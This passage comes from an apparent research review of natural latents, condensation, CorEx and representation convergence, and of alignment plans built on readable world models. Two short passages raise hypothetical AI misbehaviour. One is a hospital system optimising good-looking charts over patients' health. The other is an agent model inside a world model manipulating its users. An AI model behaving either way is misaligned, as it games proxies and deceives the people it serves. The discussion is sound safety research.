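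A perfect condensation also contains a weak natural latent, which is the collection of all latents that serve at least two variables. Each remaining latent serves only one variable, and these latents are independent given the collection, so the collection mediates between the variables. If we leave out any one variable, each latent in the collection still serves at least one of the others, so the other variables determine the whole collection.

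This last step uses perfect condensation's demanding requirement that each variable determine every latent that serves it. Exclusive-or coins can't meet it. Any latent that serves two of them would have to be a function of each, but the two are independent, so it would have to be a constant. That leaves a private bit for each coin, which makes 3 bits in total, while the coins' joint entropy is only 2 bits. Demski notes more generally that some data have no condensation that is even nearly perfect. Condensation therefore has the same difficulty with synergy as CorEx.

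### What the agreement covers

Eisenstat proves that if two people each find a perfect condensation of the same variables, their latents must correspond in groups rather than individually. Each group consists of a latent and all those above it, meaning the latents whose scope contains its own.

In the badge example, someone could store whether the first team works "days in the north or nights in the south" instead of storing its shift. Combined with the city, this determines the shift, so it can be used for the same two badges and takes the same amount of information to store. The condensation is still perfect. Two learners could agree completely about the city and the shift taken together while one of them uses a latent that hardly anyone would think to name. CorEx also scores the two versions equally. So the theorem supports reading a whole branch of the hierarchy at once, as Ruthenis's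 toy-shop example suggested, but it doesn't ensure that each latent in the branch is legible.

A real variable seldom reveals every latent behind it, so Eisenstat proposes a looser standard in *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026). In an almost perfect condensation, a latent must be revealed by a large enough subset of the variables it serves, but not necessarily by each one alone. Eisenstat's example is a bag of biased dice, in which each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice. One sum gives little information about either die's bias, but many sums that involve the same die reveal it.

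If two such condensations have latents with sufficiently different scopes, Eisenstat expects their latents to match one to one. Without that difference in scope, each latent in one condensation is determined by a small set of latents in the other. Eisenstat says such theorems can be proved, but the post explains them informally, without a full proof.

The dice example is artificial, and Eisenstat asks for better ones. Some natural cases don't seem to fit. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the trunk's position and others the branches. The branches are not much smaller than the tree, so their scopes are hard to separate from the tree's. A random walk, which steps up or down at each moment, is another hard case. One learner might summarise it by its position at times 10, 20 and 40, and another by its position at times 12, 25 and 37. None of the first learner's latents matches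 any of the second's, although a few of one learner's latents together nearly determine each of the other's.

### Looking for shared latents in real data

Neither theory has a practical algorithm for large data sets. For natural latents, the closest is the method in *Calculating natural latents via resampling*, which draws a new value for each variable from its distribution given all the others. Applied to a chunk of gas, this replaces the positions and speeds of the molecules but keeps the temperature, which can be inferred from the other chunks. If a good natural latent exists, the resampled data form one that is nearly as good. But the method needs accurate conditional probabilities for every variable, and its output is a scrambled copy of the data, so someone would still have to discover that the copy preserves a temperature.

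Wentworth and Lorell also suggest searching a data set for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any one of the three is then a stochastic natural latent over the other pair. This test takes little compute, but its errors need to be compared with a baseline. For the three noisy coins, each mediation error is 0.09 bits, while a pair of coins shares only 0.32 bits to begin with. The three errors add up to 0.27 bits, which is hardly better than using no latent at all.

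Engineers have built trainable systems from the related theory of common information. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (de Andrade, 2026) uses a network to separate the information that two vision tasks share from the information that only one needs. On six benchmarks, the network removed much of the duplication and beat separate coding for each task. Separating common information can therefore be useful in practice, but we can't infer from efficient coding whether another learner would find the same variables.

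The most direct experiment on condensation is in *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026). Kirchner took 50,000 short stretches of text, recorded a language model's internal activity at the end of each, and extracted features separately with a sparse autoencoder, PCA and random directions. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no latent whose scope was the set of word positions it shared information with, then measured how many bits the features saved compared with storing each word separately.

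On artificial data with seven known concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible saving. The score was best when each feature was on 15% of the time, the true rate for the hidden concepts. On the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder beat PCA, which beat random directions, for both a tiny model and GPT-2 small. The autoencoder's top feature detected the phrase "once upon a time there was a", which connects many positions.

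In another test, GPT-2 had to recognise that a word had appeared earlier, and PCA got a better condensation score than the autoencoder. The shared fact was which of fifty words had appeared, which carries 5.6 bits. The autoencoder used its four features for single words, each active about 2% of the time and carrying at most 0.14 bits. PCA's four features each picked out about a fifth of the words and could carry up to 0.72 bits. But "the word is one of these ten" is harder to name than "the word is *gym*", so the condensation score doesn't measure legibility. When a language model wrote explanations of the top features from the story openings and used them to predict new cases, accuracy averaged 62% for the autoencoder and 55% for PCA, compared with 50% for guessing.

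The scopes also depended on how Kirchner assigned them. A topic that concerns three words shares information with all three, but deleting it from the model's activity affects only the predictions for the second and third, because the model predicts the first before its activity represents the topic. Assigning scope by deletion therefore leaves out the first word and gives a worse score than assigning it by shared information. On random stretches of web text, no feature set scored more than about 0.1 bits better or worse than storing the words separately. Kirchner attributes this to using word positions as the variables, since the fifth word of one stretch has nothing special in common with the fifth word of another. Checking every possible scope would be impractical for longer texts, because fifty words have about 10¹⁵ of them.

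Kirchner did not test the agreement theorem and calls this the biggest gap in the work. A test could use two autoencoders trained from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that many features in one autoencoder would have no one-to-one match in the other, but that would not refute the theorem. The test would first have to establish that both sets of latents score well, and then check whether each latent, together with those above it, determines its counterpart in the other set.

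## Plans to build safety tools on learned abstraction hierarchies

Alignment researchers want to use shared latents to build two tools. The first would locate human concepts inside a trained AI system, and the second would be a readable world model without an agent.

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that people could align an AI system if they could read and edit its world model, even if its plans and goals stayed opaque. For example, if inspectors found a hospital system's latent for patients' health, they could retrain the system to pursue that latent instead of good-looking charts. They could also keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it, which would leave behind any bad goals the old one had picked up.

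Ruthenis expects the world model to be easier to read than the rest of the system because many other parts have to use it. A planner must look up any concept it needs, so the concepts should share a format, and anyone who worked out that format could read them all. Early language models didn't match this expectation well. When researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being in Rome but didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome. Ruthenis suspects either that researchers had not yet found the actual world model or that only more capable systems form one.

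The second tool, the standalone world model of *Research Agenda*, would have to be powerful enough to produce, for example, a complete method for interpreting neural networks or a way to enhance human intelligence.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Both plans rely on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Natural Abstractions* breaks into four claims that could fail separately. The first is that most learners use abstractions from the same small set. The second is that these abstractions are distinct, so the set includes a gear's speed and its temperature but not every possible blend of the two. The third is that a general learner can learn any abstraction in the set once it becomes relevant, as someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples. The fourth is that people and machine-learning systems are both learners of this kind.

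If only the first claim held, an AI system and a person might draw on different parts of the pool and have few concepts in common. If a general learner can learn any item in the pool, people would be able to understand an AI's unfamiliar concepts. No theorem supported the claim about distinct items when the review appeared in 2023, because the theory then treated all redundant information as a single lump.

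### Whether trained networks converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they found its nearest neighbours in each model's internal space and measured how many the two models shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes: few representations suit many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks favour simple solutions.

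The overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours for each, that is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours per item, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The models clearly have something in common, but most neighbours still differ. More detailed captions raised the overlap, so part of the gap comes from details that short captions leave out.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world. Some learners that predict which observations occur together end up with a representation in which the similarity of a and b is, up to a constant,

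log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance, and its average is their mutual information. Images and captions of the same events would give the same values, but the proof requires every observation to identify its event completely, and no photograph or caption does.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić later found, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), that some of the apparent convergence was an effect of model size. Wide networks can look similar even when they process unrelated data, and deep networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers shuffled the images and captions to measure the scores that chance would produce, then corrected for chance. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between language ability and linear CKA, which compares all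 the similarities among items at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall layout.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found agreement on a larger scale too. It connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also rose with model size after correction. Agreement on distances was much weaker. When a 1% difference in distance cut a link's credit to 37%, less than 6% of the original score remained. Such a strict rule would lower almost any score, but the rise with model size also flattened, which is better evidence that agreement on distances is weak.

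Two networks could score highly on these measures without having the same latents, because a rotation like the one that mixed a face's lighting and expression leaves every distance and neighbour unchanged. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models could converge because their developers often try to imitate human reasoning.

Philosophical critics question what the convergence means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation alone cannot settle what a representation is about. For example, the newsgroup latent matched both an author and the author's favourite quotation, so correlation could not show which one it represented, and finding the same latent in a second model would not have helped. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects that they cannot converge to a probability distribution over events, because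 such a distribution is not a representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about what representations would converge to.

### Criticisms of Wentworth's programme

Wentworth accepted several of the criticisms in *Natural Abstractions*, including that information theory ignores how a system encodes information. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but nobody without the key can use it, and translating between two systems' latents could be just as hard. Wentworth said that encoding had become the main focus of the work.

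Another criticism is that an early theorem in the programme reveals little about information that matters only nearby, such as a gear's speed, which matters to someone a few feet away but to nobody in another galaxy. The theorem states that as information passes through an endless chain of intermediaries, each part of it either survives perfectly or disappears. Wentworth agreed with this criticism too, and the later error bounds for approximate natural latents partly resolve it. Wentworth also withdrew a statement that small summaries of distant systems were "basically proven", because the theorem doesn't address their size.

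The critics and Wentworth disagreed more deeply about experiments. The critics found it worrying that no major test had appeared almost two years after Wentworth announced plans to test the hypothesis. Wentworth had run small checks on networks trained on handwritten digits, and replied that the aim was to find the right answers quickly, not to produce evidence that would persuade others. That may be a sensible way to develop a theory, but people who rely on a safety tool need persuasive evidence.

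They also disagreed about interpretability research. Wentworth thinks researchers need a mathematical account of structures in the world before they can recognise them in a network. He argues that knowing a network's inputs and circuitry is not enough, since we already have both for every network. The critics agreed that interpretability must connect a network's insides to the world, but thought existing methods were already making progress without such a theory.

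### Compressing the world into readable code

Ruthenis's agenda starts from how people handle complexity. We understand a body through its organs and an organ through its cells, and each step requires no more information than working memory can hold. Ruthenis infers that the world itself can be described in steps that are each simple given the previous ones. The shortest lossless description should have this form, because it would include each shared fact only once, at the level where it applies.

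A short description can still be unreadable, so Ruthenis would measure length in a language people already know, such as Python. The compressor could add better concepts only by defining them in Python, and those definitions would count towards the total length. A neural network would make a long definition, because each of its millions of connection strengths adds to the length. A chain of simple definitions should be shorter, and a reader could trace any term back to familiar ones.

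This argument assumes that such chains exist. If the shortest way to recognise a dog takes millions of numbers, the compressor will output all of them. The shortest description is also not necessarily clear, since it may store corrections, such as whether coin B differs from coin A. Ruthenis proposes that readers "restore" a concept by combining each correction with everything above it, but this adds work at every level.

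The agenda divides the task into three subproblems:

- **Abstraction-learning** finds the hierarchy when many samples share one fixed structure. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed.
- **"Truesight"** recognises a known abstraction when it appears in different variables, like the moving glider. Ruthenis has a concept of how this would work but no formal version.
- **Dataset assembly** sorts raw data into sets with a common structure. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas.

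Dataset assembly is necessary because the other two subproblems depend on each other. Learning an abstraction takes many examples of it, and finding those examples requires knowing the abstraction. In September 2025, Ruthenis optimistically expected the whole project to take three to five years. The theory of abstraction-learning advanced in 2026, when Lorell repaired the theorem about deterministic natural latents and Eisenstat proposed a looser form of condensation. Neither result addresses dataset assembly or the remaining subproblem.

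### An algorithm for every subset

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* sketches a procedure for abstraction-learning:

1. For every group of variables, find a synergistic variable. It should carry as much information as possible about the group's joint state while revealing nothing about any smaller group within it.
2. Add these synergistic variables to the original ones to form a pool.
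3. For every group in the pool, define a variable that holds whatever all the members share.
4. Where one group contains another, remove from the smaller group's variable anything that the larger group's variable already holds.
5. Delete the variables that are now empty and arrange the rest in a hierarchy, with larger groups above the smaller groups they contain.

Steps 3 to 5 work well by themselves on the four badges from the condensation example. All four badges share the city. The first two share the city and a shift, so only the shift remains in their shared variable after step 4. The first and third share only the city, so their variable ends up empty. Each badge keeps its own locker number. The result takes 7 bits, which is exactly the badges' joint entropy.

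Steps 1 and 2 deal with cases like the exclusive-or coins. The synergistic variable for the first two coins records whether they differ, and it always matches the third coin. Step 3 finds this match and so captures the rule that CorEx's latents miss.

Ruthenis thinks everyday concepts combine redundant and synergistic information. You can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, but you can from a skull or a strand of DNA. "Dog" would be redundant across such features, each of which is synergistic over atoms. This holds only if we already know we are looking at an ordinary animal, because a statue can also have a dog's head.

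However, adding synergistic variables double-counts information. Two independent coins hold 2 bits, but the algorithm also records whether they differ, for a total of 3. For ten independent coins, it adds a variable for every group of two or more, so a 10-bit description grows to 1,023 bits, which defeats the purpose of compression. Ruthenis suggests that synergistic variables may describe the kind of system rather than its current state, so the total should include information about the model itself, but concedes that this idea may be flawed.

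A commenter proposed ignoring synergy and accepting a less exact result, as condensation does. Ruthenis objected that synergy is too important a feature of reality to ignore. The commenter also suggested letting one variable depend directly on several others. In the exclusive-or example, the third coin would then need no extra bits, because the first two determine it. Ruthenis found this workable but inelegant.

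The procedure is also far too slow as written. Five variables form 31 groups, so the pool can hold 31 variables, and step 3 must then check about two billion groups. With ten variables, that number has more than 300 digits. Ruthenis acknowledges that any practical version would need shortcuts for choosing which groups to try.

### Partial information decomposition

Ruthenis noticed that the algorithm closely resembles partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010. It splits the information that several sources carry about a target. With two sources, there are four parts:

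I(X₁, X₂; Z) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

If both sources copy the target coin, the redundant part is 1 bit and the others are zero. If the target records whether two independent coins differ, the whole bit is synergistic. Most cases are less clear, because we can measure only the information from each source alone and from both together, which gives three equations for four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to define one of the parts, usually redundancy, and they disagree about the definition. A related method, partial entropy decomposition, divides the joint entropy of the variables themselves and needs no separate target, so it is closer to what Ruthenis wants.

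These methods calculate amounts of information, while Ruthenis wants a variable for each amount. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* therefore calls the goal a "constructive" version of the decomposition. Variables are harder to subtract than numbers. For example, two noisy coins share information but have no exact common part for step 3 to extract. Ruthenis assumes that good approximations exist in practice.

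General decompositions also face impossibility results. According to *Natural Abstractions*, researchers have proved that no measure of redundancy can have all the properties they want. A commenter on Ruthenis's post cited a newer result that seems to rule out any general decomposition into non-negative parts when there are many variables.

The exclusive-or coins show how the conflict arises. Suppose the target is all three coins together, which hold 2 bits. Each coin reveals 1 bit of the target. If no two coins reveal the same bit, which seems natural because every pair is independent, their contributions add up to 3 bits, so the remaining parts must add up to −1. A negative entry may be acceptable in a table of amounts, but no variable can carry a negative amount of information.

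Ruthenis replies that such theorems cover every possible distribution, whereas the real world has special structure that an algorithm can exploit. That may be true, but exclusive-or is an ordinary operation that computers use constantly. Wentworth set partial information decomposition aside because it deals with small systems, where Wentworth doesn't expect a satisfactory definition of redundancy to exist. But Ruthenis's algorithm requires such a definition for every group of variables, including small groups.

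### Objections to the agenda

One reader of *Research Agenda* objected that a good world model needs an agent, because there is no end to what one could learn. Someone could spend a lifetime studying wrinkled shirts, the reader argued, and only a learner with goals can decide what is worth studying. Ruthenis replied that people can decide by choosing the data, and that the model can store basic concepts and combine them on request, just as we can imagine a triangular light bulb without having stored one. Leaving the choice to people seems reasonable, but compression gives little weight to rare dangers even within the data they choose.

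Another reader said that the agenda requires a nearly complete solution to program induction, which means inferring a program from examples. Ruthenis answered that a problem can look impossible from one field and manageable from another, just as travelling at 120 km/h might have seemed, before the car, to require a revolution in horse breeding. The reader pointed out that program-induction researchers already use neural networks and hierarchical representations, and asked whether work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithm. Ruthenis offered to explain the reasons for optimism privately, so the published exchange contains no full answer.

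A related objection is based on Shane Legg's 2006 proof that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis replied that something complex can still be easy to navigate. Wikipedia is far too large to hold in mind, but readers can find and understand the article they need. Legg's proof doesn't rule out a readable world model, but it hasn't been shown that a powerful predictor would divide into parts as neatly as an encyclopedia divides into articles.

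The most direct safety objection is that the world contains agents, so an accurate model of it must contain models of agents. A detailed enough model of an agent might try to manipulate whoever used the world model. Ruthenis considers this one of the main ways the project could fail, and suggests leaving agents out of the data. A model of physics and biology might be enough to find ways to enhance human intelligence. Ruthenis also expects a model built from abstractions to predict what agents do without simulating them in detail. The critic answered that agents emerge from biology and influence nearly all recorded data, so removing them could make the model unreliable. Leaving people out would also remove the concepts of human values that alignment researchers hope to find.

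An algorithm that could build an interpretable world model would itself be dangerous, because someone could add a planner and turn the model into an agent. Ruthenis agrees and would share the sensitive parts only with people who understand the risk. The reader who raised this concern noted that developers quickly turned language models into agents, and that the founders of AI companies probably made similar promises about caution. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check the method.

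### What CorEx could contribute now

A CorEx-style hierarchy could meet some of these needs today.

| Need | CorEx-style hierarchy |
|---|---|
| Find redundant groups among many variables | Yes, without checking every group |
| Give definitions that people can follow | Partly; users can list the weights in the original version but not in neural ones |
| Represent synergistic rules | No |
| Recognise objects that move between variables | No |
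| Predict how the world changes | No, it needs a separate model |
| Work without an agent | Yes |
| Find latents that other learners share | Largely untested |

CorEx's most realistic role in Ruthenis's agenda would be as a shortcut for step 3. It could propose groups of variables that seem to share information, and a slower method could then work out exactly what they share. This would avoid most of the enumeration but would miss any group whose members are related only through synergy.

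Researchers could look for concepts inside a trained AI system by running CorEx on recordings of the network's activity. Each latent would be a candidate concept. Researchers could name it, test the name on new inputs, and then change the activity it depends on to see whether the system's behaviour changes as they would expect from the name.
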